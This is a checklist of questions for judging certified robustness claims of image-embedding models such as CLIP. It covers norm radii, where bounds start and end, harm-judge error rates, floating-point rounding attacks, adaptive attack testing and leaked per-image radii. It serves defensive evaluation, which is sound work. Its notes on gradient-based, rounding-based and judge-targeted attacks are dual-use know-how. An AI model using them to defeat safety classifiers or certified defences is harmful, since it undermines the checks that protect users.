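1. Which norm, image size and brightness scale does the radius use? An ℓ2 radius r for n values between 0 and 1 covers a uniform shift of $255r/\sqrt n$ brightness steps. If the radius applies after CLIP's preprocessing, divide it by about 3.7 first.
2. Where does the bound start? It may start at the uploaded file, the resized image or only the embedding, as in Espresso. A bound that starts at the embedding covers no image until someone also bounds the encoder.
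3. Where does it end? A limit on the embedding, a fixed ranking and a judge's verdict are different guarantees. If a judge of harm decides, ask for its error rate in each direction and whether an attacker can write to it through the model's answers.
4. Is the embedding tolerance small enough for the application? Compare it with the angle to the nearest boundary with a wrong text.
5. Which texts and stored items are fixed? New ones require a new calculation, and a radius from an approximation of the noisy embeddings is an estimate.
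6. Does the radius allow for errors in computation? For smoothing, look for a confidence bound, the number of copies, and whether the working system uses as many. For a Lipschitz bound, check that each layer's constant is an upper limit. Rounding can matter too. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) could not reproduce a reported attack based on rounding errors, but proposes a fix that prevents such attacks.
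7. How many of the certified answers do people consider correct? The share of inputs with a certificate does not answer this.
8. Does the ball contain other meanings? Ask for the closest known pair of images that need different embeddings, and check that the radius is below half their distance.
9. Did the attack tests take the whole defence into account? The attacker should compute gradients through every component, average over any randomness, and raise the budget until the defence fails. If accuracy barely falls at enormous budgets, suspect the attack.
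10. What protects the system from stickers, rotations, new images and edited texts? These need separate defences if the certificate covers only a small norm ball around an image.
11. Who can see the radius for an individual image? Anyone who can may use it to guide an attack.
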